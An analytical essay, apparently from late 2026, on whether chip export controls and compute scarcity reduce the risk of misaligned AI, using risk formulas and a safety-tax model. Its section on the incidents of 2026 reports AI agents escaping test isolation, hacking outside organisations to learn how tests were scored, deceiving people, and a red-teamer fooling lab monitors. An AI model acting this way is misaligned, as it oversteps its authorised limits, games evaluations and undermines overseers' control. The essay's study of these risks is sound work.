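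Finished chips then need electricity. Anthropic warns in its filing that permits, lawsuits and supply-chain problems could delay power connections. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users. Microsoft has already lowered its 2026 spending forecast because of what it said were late deliveries of capacity from other companies, according to Fitzgerald, though only by about 3 per cent, from $175 billion to $170 billion.

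A company can be "compute-constrained" and still quadruple its spending on compute in a year. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, calculates from the filing that Anthropic's quarterly spending on compute rose from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, doubling every six months. Gan cautions that Anthropic was among the fastest-growing laboratories and that spending is not the same as physical compute.

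### Physical scarcity and policy limits

A shortage and a legal cap could leave a developer with the same number of chips, but only the cap can serve a safety purpose. The severity of a shortage depends on factory output, memory production and grid connections, and nobody sets these with the risk from AI in mind. Shortages also tend to end because high prices encourage suppliers to expand. A government could choose the level of a cap, apply it only to the most dangerous training runs and keep it in place until developers met a safety standard.

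A cap could apply only to leading developers, while a shortage affects everyone who needs chips, including hospitals and universities. Scarce chips tend to go to the buyers who can pay the most and sign the longest contracts, including the leading developers. A shortage may therefore slow the leaders while widening their advantage over smaller firms.

A model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a rough estimate of how much a compute shortage could slow the leading developers. It covers a period in which AI does more and more of the research needed to improve AI, from when AI can automate coding to when it outperforms top human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. In the model, progress at a given level of capability is proportional to the square root of the compute used for research on stronger models, so halving that compute cuts the pace to 1/√2, or about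 71 per cent, of its previous level.

If compute stayed constant, this would delay the end of the period by 7.5 months. In Gan's baseline, compute doubles every six months, so a slowed laboratory reaches the later stages when compute is more plentiful, and the delay is only 4.1 months. Gan derives this for a laboratory that halves the share of its compute devoted to research, but the equations give the same delay for a shortage that halves research compute throughout. The square root and the 18 months are assumptions. If they are roughly right, even a severe shortage delays the most capable systems by months, and the length of the delay does not depend on how long safety work would take.

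### What a squeezed laboratory cuts first

A shortage's effect on the risk of misaligned AI also depends on what a laboratory cuts. It can serve fewer customers, do less *capability research* (work that makes models stronger), or do less *safety research* (work that makes models less likely to cause harm). A laboratory that serves fewer customers to maintain its capability research can approach dangerous capabilities almost as quickly as before.

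Gan mainly asks whether customers or capability research should give up compute for additional safety research, but the accounts Gan uses also help show what Anthropic protects. Tom's Hardware breaks down Anthropic's compute spending as follows, with estimates in the last two rows.

| Use of compute | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uses | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
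| Paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3 times |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9 times |

Paying customers received 44 per cent of the compute budget in the first period and 27 per cent in the second, although they wanted more than Anthropic could supply. Gan infers that the company sells less compute than it could to keep some for research, and so values a unit of compute more for research than for the revenue it would earn from customers. The filing's description of Anthropic as "first and foremost a research lab" supports this.

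The inference is plausible, but the accounts don't prove it. Anthropic has made its models cheaper to run, so it can serve more people for each dollar, and it doesn't disclose how it divides its compute. Other laboratories may divide theirs differently. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI moved in the opposite direction, with research and development falling from about three quarters of its compute budget in 2024 to about half in 2025.

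There is less evidence about safety research. Anthropic estimated that safety research used about 6 per cent of its research compute in one week of 2026, based on staff's best efforts to label their work. If research uses about two thirds of all compute, safety research uses about 4 per cent of the total. One week's figure can't show whether that share falls when chips are scarce.

Gan's formulas suggest that a laboratory would gain little by cutting safety research. In the baseline, capability research takes 50 per cent of compute, safety research 5 per cent and customers 45 per cent. Moving the entire safety share to capability research would speed up progress by about 5 per cent (√(55/50) ≈ 1.05). Learning about safety would fall by half, because Gan assumes that half of it continues without dedicated compute. The customers' share is nine times as large as the safety share, so a laboratory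 looking for spare chips would find far more there. But a company in a close race might still cut safety research for the extra 5 per cent.

On this evidence, customers are the most likely to lose out first, at least at Anthropic. The shortage therefore slows the development of dangerous capabilities less than complaints about missing compute might suggest.

### Where the denied chips go

When chips are scarce, export controls also affect the leaders' supply directly, because a manufacturer that can't sell to one buyer sells to another. Suppose, for illustration, that manufacturers make 10 units of chips a year, that a Chinese buyer would take 1.5 of them without export controls, and that the leading developers take 60 per cent of whatever remains.

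- Without controls, the leaders get 0.6 × (10 − 1.5) = 5.1 units.
- If the controls exclude the Chinese buyer completely, they get 0.6 × 10 = 6.0 units.

The leaders' supply rises by 0.9 units, or about 18 per cent. The percentage doesn't depend on the 60 per cent figure, because every remaining buyer's supply grows by the same proportion, 1.5/8.5. The formula used earlier to turn a compute deficit into a delay implies that 18 per cent more compute brings a given capability forward by about three weeks if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and by about six weeks if it grows fourfold. If the leaders are the most likely source of a misaligned system, an embargo on their rivals therefore slightly shortens the time available to prevent one.

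The effect disappears if manufacturers have spare capacity, because the leaders would already have as many chips as they were willing to pay for. Manufacturers would respond to the embargo by making 8.5 units instead of 10. The effect also disappears for chips made only for the excluded market. American developers have little use for the slower versions that Nvidia designed for China, so blocking the sale of finished ones doesn't help them. They would benefit later if Nvidia used the same factory time and memory to make its standard chips. And if the leaders lack electricity, they can't use extra chips until they have a data center with enough power to run them.

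Legal chip sales to China are now so small that redirecting them would add little to the leading developers' supply. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips sold to the region in the three months to October 2026, and that it had stopped selling the licensed H200. That income is about 1 per cent of what the four largest American spenders invested in the third quarter. The total effect of the controls on the leaders' supply cannot be observed, but it is probably larger than current sales suggest, because Chinese companies would presumably have bought far more if there had been no controls since 2022.

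The November 2026 rule has a more immediate effect because it frees chips that are already installed, which American laboratories can rent without waiting for new ones to be made. The surplus capacity reported in Asia suggests that these transfers take time, since an operator has to find a new customer and the customer has to move its work.

### The GAIN AI Act

The GAIN AI Act would have written this priority for American buyers into law. Eastland says it was meant to give US companies first claim on AI chips before manufacturers could send them to China. In a severe shortage, this would work like an embargo, because American buyers could take all 10 units in the example. If there were spare capacity, the Chinese buyer could still get its 1.5 units.

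Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, sponsored the proposal. The Senate passed it in October 2025, but negotiators later removed it from the annual defence bill amid White House opposition, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Nvidia also opposed it. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against a bill to do that.

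The GAIN AI Act has not become law, but the January 2026 conditions on H200 sales to China are a weaker form of the same idea. One condition is that exporters certify that US supply is sufficient, according to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026).

Banks has since turned to the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it and that the Senate included a companion version in its defence bill. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to keep the measure in the final bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Unlike a rule that puts American buyers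 first, a ban would apply even if chips became plentiful.

### A weaker version of the premise

The leading developers are not fully supplied. Anthropic had customers it could not serve, and at times both it and Microsoft got capacity more slowly than they had planned. The second premise of the asymmetry argument still holds, because it claims only that the controls don't deny chips to the leaders. The leaders are better supplied than almost anyone else and are short of chips only relative to very fast-growing demand. If the controls affect the leaders' supply at all, they increase it.

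Because of the shortage, limited factory output and grid capacity now constrain the leading developers more than any law does. Governments loosen this constraint when they speed up grid connections or subsidise new memory plants, whether or not they have considered the effect on safety.

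## Are the leading developers the likeliest builders of a misaligned system?

The leading developers' ample supply of chips matters for misalignment only if a catastrophically misaligned system is most likely to come from one of them, which is premise 3 of the asymmetry argument. No such catastrophe has happened, so researchers have no cases to count, but they can study who reaches dangerous capabilities first, how *AI agents* (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) behave at the leading companies, and how carefully other developers work. There is far less evidence on the last of these than on the first two.

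### Why the danger may start with the leaders

An AI system would probably have to get past computer security to escape human control, so hacking skill is one of the more relevant things to measure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has measured it since 2023. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the most capable models have consistently been closed-weight, meaning their developers keep the weights private. Recent Chinese open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

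AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a combined measure of capabilities. The two institutes also tested Moonshot's newest model together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models.

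The leading developer reaches each level of capability before anyone has practice controlling such a system. Trailing developers eventually reach the same level, but by then they can learn from the leader's mistakes, if the leader has published them, and everyone else has had a few months to prepare.

A misaligned system can also do more harm the more capable it is. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, studied the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. It examined whether these agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but lacked the means to make it highly robust against the companies' security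 measures. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. A rogue deployment needs those skills to survive, and if they follow the same pattern as hacking, the leading developers' systems will acquire them first.

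Leading developers also give their newest systems a great deal of access, because they use them to build the next ones. METR found agents doing significant engineering work inside the companies. To test Anthropic's safeguards, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's written reasoning. METR concludes that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. That conclusion depends on models continuing to reason in words that a monitor can follow.

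### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking skill, its agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and from one another. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents in unauthorised contact with one another, about 700 of which took part in the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task and joined it anyway, while others refused.

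OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the behaviour partly to training that had rewarded similar cheating, and partly to the agents' persistence with tasks that may have had no solution. The company also admits that it ran these tests without the safeguards of its public products. It later found that the instructions and software that surround a model in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

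Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. One internal team noticed some of the behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. OpenAI is wealthy and has a large safety staff, yet it lost control of a system it was using only internally. Premise 3 is about failures of this kind on a far larger scale.

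Other leading developers' models have done similar things. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests. In the same week, AISI found that agents in one of its own tests had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions. The most serious was an attempt to add harmful code to a public software project, which a human reviewer rejected. AISI found no resulting harm.

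Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in 44 runs, but that doesn't prove they are safer. A model that misbehaved as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, in about 3 per cent of runs, would have a 28 per cent chance of no incidents in 44 independent runs. Mythos 5's rate of 21 per cent is also unreliable, because most of its actions belonged to one sustained effort and later agents found and reused what an earlier one had left behind. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is outside these conditions.

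In METR's study, which provides the evidence on Google and Meta, agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Examples of overstepping include leaving a closed test environment and using the internet without permission. In September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept within its authorised scope in internal tests. This case supports both sides, because the leader built a system that it could not fully trust but found the problem in its own tests before release.

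In most of these incidents, the agents were trying to complete a task they had been given. METR knows of no egregious attempt by an agent to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The incidents show that leading developers cannot yet reliably keep capable agents within bounds. They don't show how likely a catastrophe is, or that trailing developers would have done better.

### How careful are the trailing developers?

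The broadest comparison of safety practice is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The next table gives the overall grades and the grades for three of the areas. "Risk assessment" covers testing for dangerous abilities, "current harms" includes safety benchmarks, privacy and past incidents, and "existential safety" covers preparation for systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

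| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D− | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− | F | C− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | C− | F | No |
| xAI | F | D− | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D− | F | No |
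| Mistral | F | F | F | F | No |

The three companies with the best grades are also the three counted as leaders in the asymmetry argument. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These findings are the best available support for the claim that trailing developers take less care.

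But the index relies mainly on what companies disclose, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell poor practice from poor transparency. The overall grades follow disclosure closely, with the five companies that answered the institute's survey scoring highest. Outsiders can run safety benchmarks without a company's help, so the "current harms" grades should depend less on disclosure, although they also cover some company policies. On these grades, Z.ai and Alibaba come within a third of a grade of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In risk assessment, where graders need to know what a company tests for, Z.ai and Alibaba fail, two full grades below the other two. Some of the overall gap therefore probably reflects differences in openness.

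No developer scores well on existential safety, the area closest to misalignment. The difference between Anthropic's D+ and DeepSeek's F is small compared with the gap between either grade and an A. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before the incidents of July. The leaders' advantage may not last either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that all three, along with Meta, have weakened earlier safety pledges.

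Government tests of Chinese models avoid the problem of disclosure, but they mostly measure performance and security rather than misalignment. NIST's 2025 *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lag in performance and have security weaknesses. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that in the joint British and American test, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Such a model is badly protected against misuse, but that doesn't make it misaligned. A developer that neglects safeguards may well neglect alignment too, but these tests don't measure whether it does.

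China also regulates its developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, point out that every AI service open to the public must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China before it launches. More than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. The United States had no equivalent federal requirement when they wrote, only a voluntary review.

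The number of registrations measures compliance, though, and is little evidence of whether the assessment could detect a system that pursues unintended goals. Developers also don't have to register a model until they deploy it publicly. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was internal, so a Chinese developer in the same position would not have had to register it under this rule. Graders for the Future of Life Institute criticised Chinese companies for leaving the matter to the state, and called this strategy for highly advanced AI "complete passivity".

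### Weights that nobody can recall

Many trailing developers publish their weights, and this may be the best reason to doubt premise 3. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction came from instructions and software around the model, not from the weights. A company that keeps its weights can add such protections, monitor the model and withdraw it, as OpenAI did when it quarantined the weights of the model responsible for the July attack. Once weights are published, nobody can do these things for every copy. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove the guardrails built into an open-weight model. If thousands of people run a model capable of escaping control, the outcome may depend on the least careful of them.

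This argument applies to released models and not to trailing developers as such. Some Chinese laboratories now keep their best models private, and a leading developer could publish its weights or have them stolen. Open weights also let independent researchers examine a model without its developer's consent, so they might find a dangerous tendency the developer missed or hid.

A developer trying to catch up could also plausibly cut corners, because safety tests take time and staff. Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that China is putting the race ahead of everything else. They note that Beijing advised Chinese laboratories not to buy Nvidia's H200, although it is better than the Chinese chips available to them. That is fair evidence of the government's priorities, which include building up a domestic chip industry, but not of whether a laboratory short of chips uses less of its compute for safety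 tests. The leaders are also under pressure from one another, and OpenAI's missed warnings show that haste or poor communication can do damage at a leading developer too.

### Why the public record is lopsided

Almost all the known incidents involve leading developers, but this is not strong evidence for premise 3, because developers don't all notice and publish their incidents equally often. Suppose that in one year a leader has ten serious incidents, notices eight and publishes six, while a trailing developer has twenty, notices six and publishes one. Judged by public reports, the leader would seem six times as dangerous, even though it had half as many incidents.

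Even the leading developers' record is incomplete. METR let companies leave its study silently any time before they approved the release of their information, allowed them to redact details, and avoided inviting comparisons between them. In Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the July attack, OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. The investigators stand by their findings, but a company that admits an incident and opens its files still suffers damage to its reputation that a silent company avoids.

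Some incidents come to light even if the developer hides them, because the victims can report them. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. If Chinese agents were regularly breaking into outside systems, some of the targets would probably notice, although they might not know whom to blame. Misbehaviour that stays inside a company has no outside victims to report it, so the lack of reports from trailing developers is very weak evidence that it isn't happening.

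METR wants independent researchers to investigate serious incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists the questions investigators should answer, including which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people and whether a particular part of the training caused the behaviour. If only the leading developers agree to such investigations, we will learn more about them and the record will become more lopsided. A fairer comparison would use the same tests and conditions for open-weight Chinese models and the leaders' models, with enough runs to detect rare behaviour.

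### A two-developer example

An example with one leader and one trailing developer shows how much these uncertainties matter. Let *a* be the chance that the leader's system causes a catastrophe. If it doesn't, the trailing developer later builds an equally capable system. Let *b* be the chance that this second system would cause a catastrophe in an unprepared world, and *c* the chance that protection built in the meantime prevents that catastrophe. Such protection might be better computer security, or an alignment method that the leader publishes and the trailing developer adopts.

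The second catastrophe can happen only if the first does not, which has probability 1 − *a*, and if the protection fails, which has probability 1 − *c*. The total risk is therefore

*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)*b*.

In an invented example, *a* is 10 per cent and *b* is 20 per cent, so the trailing developer is twice as dangerous. If the interval is short and *c* is 0.2, the total is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 24.4 per cent. A longer delay that raises *c* to 0.6 cuts the total substantially, to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40 × 0.20 = 17.2 per cent. But delaying the trailing developer can never bring the total below *a*, the leader's 10 per cent.

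The delay needed to raise *c* that far depends on how quickly defenders can deploy their protection. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the misuse of powerful AI and finds that a head start helps only if defenders finish deploying their protection before the other side has the capability. The same applies here. If the chance of finishing in any given month is constant, as Commey assumes, and protection takes two years on average, then *c* = 1 − e<sup>−*d*/2</sup> after a delay of *d* years. A *c* of 0.2 requires a delay of a little over five months, close to the measured lag of Chinese models. A *c* of 0.6 requires 22 months, close to the top of Anthropic's range for a possible lead in 2028. Lengthening the delay from six months to twelve would cut the total risk from 24.0 to 20.9 per cent.

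Premise 3 fails when the trailing developer's contribution to the total is larger than the leader's, that is, when

*b* > *a* / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *c*)].

The next table gives the value that *b* must exceed.

| Leader's risk *a* | No protection (*c* = 0) | *c* = 0.2 | *c* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.3% | 6.6% | 13.2% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| 30% | 42.9% | 53.6% | Impossible |

With the numbers used above, the premise is false when *c* is 0.2, because the trailing developer contributes 14.4 points and the leader 10. It becomes true when *c* is 0.6, because the trailing developer's contribution falls to 7.2. Whether the leaders are the most likely source of a catastrophe thus depends partly on the controls, since more effective controls increase the leaders' share of the remaining risk.

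If both developers are equally dangerous, the premise always holds, since the leader goes first and the world has time to prepare for the second. When *a* is 10 per cent, the trailing developer must be at least 1.4 times as dangerous for the premise to fail if *c* is 0.2, and 2.8 times if *c* is 0.6. Someone who thinks misalignment is very hard to prevent and puts *a* at 50 per cent or more can't reject the premise at any value of *b*.

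The example's simplifications favour different sides. There are several trailing developers, and *b* has to cover them all. Five with an independent risk of 5 per cent each give a *b* of 22.6 per cent, so the group could overturn the premise even though each member is only half as dangerous as the leader. But *b* is the risk once the leader has built such a system without a catastrophe. That success would be some evidence that such systems are easier to control than people feared, which should lower the estimate of *b*. In the formula, a longer delay also leaves *a* unchanged, which many supporters of the controls deny.

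On the evidence from 2026, trailing developers are probably less careful, and their released weights are harder to contain. Nobody can convert grades and misuse tests into a ratio of risks, so a factor of 1.4 is plausible and 2.8 is conceivable. Premise 3 is plausible but unproven, though the argument needs only a weaker claim. Even if the trailing developer contributes 14.4 points of a total of 24.4, controls aimed at it cannot reduce the other 10.

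The controls don't apply to every careless developer either. Two of the three companies with failing grades in the safety index are xAI, which is American, and Mistral, which is French. Both can buy the chips that DeepSeek cannot, so the controls don't delay whatever these companies add to *b*.

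## Does holding back rivals let the leader spend more on safety?

The two-developer example assumed that delaying the trailing developer leaves the leader's own risk, *a*, unchanged. If a secure lead makes the leader more careful, denying chips to China makes American systems safer too, so the controls reduce the risk of misalignment, though only indirectly.

### Spending part of a lead

Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that a lead over China would give American developers time to work on safety. If the two countries are level at every stage, he says, both will keep pushing the technology forward because of its economic and military value. Opponents of any American law that slows domestic companies will then say that China will jump ahead, and he thinks they will be right. With a two-year lead, American developers could perhaps spend six months making their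 systems safe and still be first. Amodei expects that staying ahead will require some acceleration, but he favours holding China back with export controls because going faster leaves less time to be careful. He admits that the plan "may be futile".

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in his essay series Situational Awareness (2024). He worries most about an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems take over AI research and capabilities jump within months. The leader might have to pause for six months during this period, or move much of its compute to research on controlling its systems. It could use part of a two-year lead to do this, but if its lead were only two months, he expects it would race on with no margin for safety.

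How much extra time a leader spends on safety depends on how much of its lead it is willing to give up. In Amodei's example, the leader keeps 18 months of its lead. A leader that always keeps 18 months would have no extra time for safety with a lead of six or even 12 months. If it instead spends a quarter of its lead on safety, a six-month lead gives it six weeks, and every further six months that chip controls add gives it another six weeks. Most estimates put Chinese models two to eight months behind, which at that rate would allow two weeks to two months of extra care.

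Aschenbrenner also gives a reason why a leader might not use its lead to slow down for safety. He thinks that being ahead by only months could be militarily decisive once AI systems far exceed human abilities. The leader would then give up a large advantage with each month of caution, and would be most tempted to keep going when caution mattered most. He warns too that China could steal the leading laboratories' methods or model weights, which would wipe out the lead regardless of the chip rules.

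*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the idea that winning a race makes a developer safer. It uses a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer stays safe as long as its systems' capability stays within its *safety range*, the level it knows how to handle. The developer has to hold back when capability is about to leave that range. Racing makes holding back harder and gives safety researchers less time with the systems at each level. This objection is stronger against a lead won by speed than against one won by denying chips to a rival, but chip controls can also speed up the leader, by a few weeks in the earlier example of a chip shortage.

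### The safety tax in a formal model

Whether a developer with an advantage chooses more safety depends on its incentives, which economists have modeled. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects what competing developers spend on safety. It also formalizes the *safety tax*, the extra cost of building a safe system rather than an equally capable unsafe one.

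Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (*X*<sub>p</sub>) and safety (*X*<sub>s</sub>). Its performance *p* and safety *s* are

*p* = *B* × *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>*β*</sup>

*s* = *A* × *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>*α*</sup> × *p*<sup>−*θ*</sup>.

*B* and *A* measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while *β* and *α* measure how strongly the results respond to more compute. Safety *s* is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so *s* = 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. The safety tax is represented by *θ*, which is positive when a more capable system is harder to make safe. It can also be negative, meaning that better performance goes with greater safety. This might happen if customers refused to buy unsafe products such as unreliable self-driving cars.

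The developers compete for one prize, and each developer's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all developers. If there is no disaster, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and the losers get nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer loses *d*. Developers also pay for their compute. When *θ* is positive, a developer that spends more on performance improves its own chance of winning but raises the risk of disaster for everyone.

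Substituting the first equation into the second gives safety proportional to *X*<sub>s</sub><sup>*α*</sup> × *X*<sub>p</sub><sup>−*θβ*</sup>, so multiplying both kinds of compute by *c* multiplies the odds of safety by *c*<sup>*α*−*θβ*</sup>. If *α* = *β* = 0.5 and *θ* = 1.5, the exponent is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and doubling all of a developer's compute multiplies its odds of safety by 2<sup>−0.25</sup>, or 0.84. A developer with a 90 per cent chance of safety (odds of 9) would then have a chance of about 88 per cent (odds of about 7.6). If *θ* is 0.5 instead, the same doubling raises the chance to between 91 and 92 per cent.

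A developer can avoid the loss by giving safety a larger share of its compute. With *θ* at 1.5, doubling the compute for performance makes the system about 41 per cent better by the model's measure, and the developer needs 2.8 times as much safety compute to keep its odds at 9. A lead helps with misalignment only if the leader is willing to devote this extra compute to safety.

### Cheap chips for everyone, or for one developer

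Jensen and colleagues make four claims. The first is that when identical developers all pay the same price for compute, a higher price makes a safe outcome more likely if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, and less likely if it is smaller. In the worked case, *α*/*β* is 1. When *θ* is above this threshold, more expensive chips reduce performance so much that safety improves even though developers also spend less on safety. The current chip shortage therefore does some good if *θ* is above the threshold, but does harm if it is below.

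Nobody knows which side of the line the real safety tax falls on. Jensen and colleagues cite experiments in which performance and some benchmark measures of safety improve with compute at a regular rate, but they note far less research on safety than on performance. Benchmarks on today's models also can't show how hard it will be to control much stronger ones.

The second claim comes closest to Amodei's argument. Suppose only one developer gets cheaper compute. As the price it pays falls towards zero, the chance of a safe outcome approaches 100 per cent, provided that a disaster would leave the developers worse off. The others can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop chasing performance and use its compute for safety. But unless *θ* is low, a small discount makes a safe outcome less likely, because it adds compute to a race that is still close.

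The model's prediction of near-perfect safety depends on the artificial assumption that the prize has a fixed size. Without a serious rival, even a weak system wins, so the favoured developer has no reason to build a powerful one. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that the claim is not strictly true if developers value performance for itself, for instance because they want advanced AI sooner. The assumption is a serious weakness because real AI companies can charge more for a better model even when no rival is close.

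An export control resembles a subsidy to the leader in that both make the leader's compute cheaper relative to its rival's. The two can still affect safety in opposite ways, because the control takes compute out of the race while the subsidy adds it. If two developers are identical, the total risk is the same whichever of them pays the higher price. A small price rise for one therefore changes the risk in the same direction as the same rise for both, but by half as much. It follows from the first claim that when *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, a small rise in the rival's chip price makes a disaster less likely, while a small discount for the leader makes one more likely.

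This result favors chip controls more than the second claim alone would suggest, but it applies only to small changes between equally matched developers. If *θ* is below the dividing line, making the rival's chips more expensive raises the risk. In a chip shortage, a real embargo also passes some of the denied chips on to the leaders, which would offset part of the benefit.

### Which developer should have the advantage?

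The remaining claims depend on which developers can cause a disaster. In one version of the model, any developer can cause one independently, so the chance of a safe outcome is the product of every developer's chance of avoiding disaster. In the other, only the winner can cause one, so the chance of a safe outcome is the average of those chances, weighted by how likely each developer is to win.

Suppose a leader has a 90 per cent chance of developing AI safely, its rival has a 50 per cent chance, and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning. If a safe outcome requires both developers to be safe, and their risks are independent, its probability is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 per cent. If only the winner's safety matters, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 82 per cent. If the leader's chance of winning rises to 95 per cent and nothing else changes, the probability rises to 88 per cent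 in the second case but stays at 45 per cent in the first.

Putting the safer developer ahead helps by itself only if the trailing developer's system can do no harm. Supporters of chip controls often seem to assume this, and it could be true if the winner somehow prevented everyone else from building a dangerous system. But if the controls only delay a Chinese system by some months, it is closer to the truth to assume that each developer's system poses an independent risk.

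The third claim compares developers that differ in *B*, their productivity at improving performance. If only the winner can cause a disaster, giving a discount to the more productive developer is safer than giving the same discount to its rival whenever *θ* is above −1. With independent risks, this is true only if *θ* is high enough. Jensen and colleagues explain that when safety is expensive, both developers are reluctant to pay for it, and a wider gap reduces the competitive pressure on the stronger one. When safety is cheap, a wider gap mainly leads the weaker one to cut corners on safety. American laboratories are probably more productive, so this claim gives some support to favouring them. But Jensen and colleagues also plot an example in which one developer is twice as productive as the other and the discount is 50 per cent, and there the best policy at high values of *θ* is to give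 neither developer a discount.

The fourth claim is about developers that disagree on how hard safety is to achieve. Jensen and colleagues call a developer safety-conscious if it thinks safety is hard to achieve, meaning it believes that *A* is low. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers' beliefs are far enough apart, a discount for the safety-conscious one is better. If their beliefs differ only moderately, helping the careless one may be safer. The claim fails if the risks are independent.

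Helping a careless developer can reduce the total risk because such a developer responds strongly to competition. When its careful rival gets an advantage, it cuts safety to keep up, and the careful one may not be able to make up for that. If the careless developer has the advantage instead, it feels less pressure, and its careful rival won't sacrifice much safety to catch up. Jensen and colleagues find the same pattern in many cases when they define a safety-conscious developer as one that expects to lose more from a disaster. So even if American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones, as their safety grades suggest, widening their lead wouldn't necessarily reduce the total risk.

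Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many combinations of parameters and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried, but they did not prove any of these claims. Developers in the model choose only once and at the same time. An advantage means a better chance of winning, not a lead in months that a developer could use for safety work.

### How large does the gap have to be?

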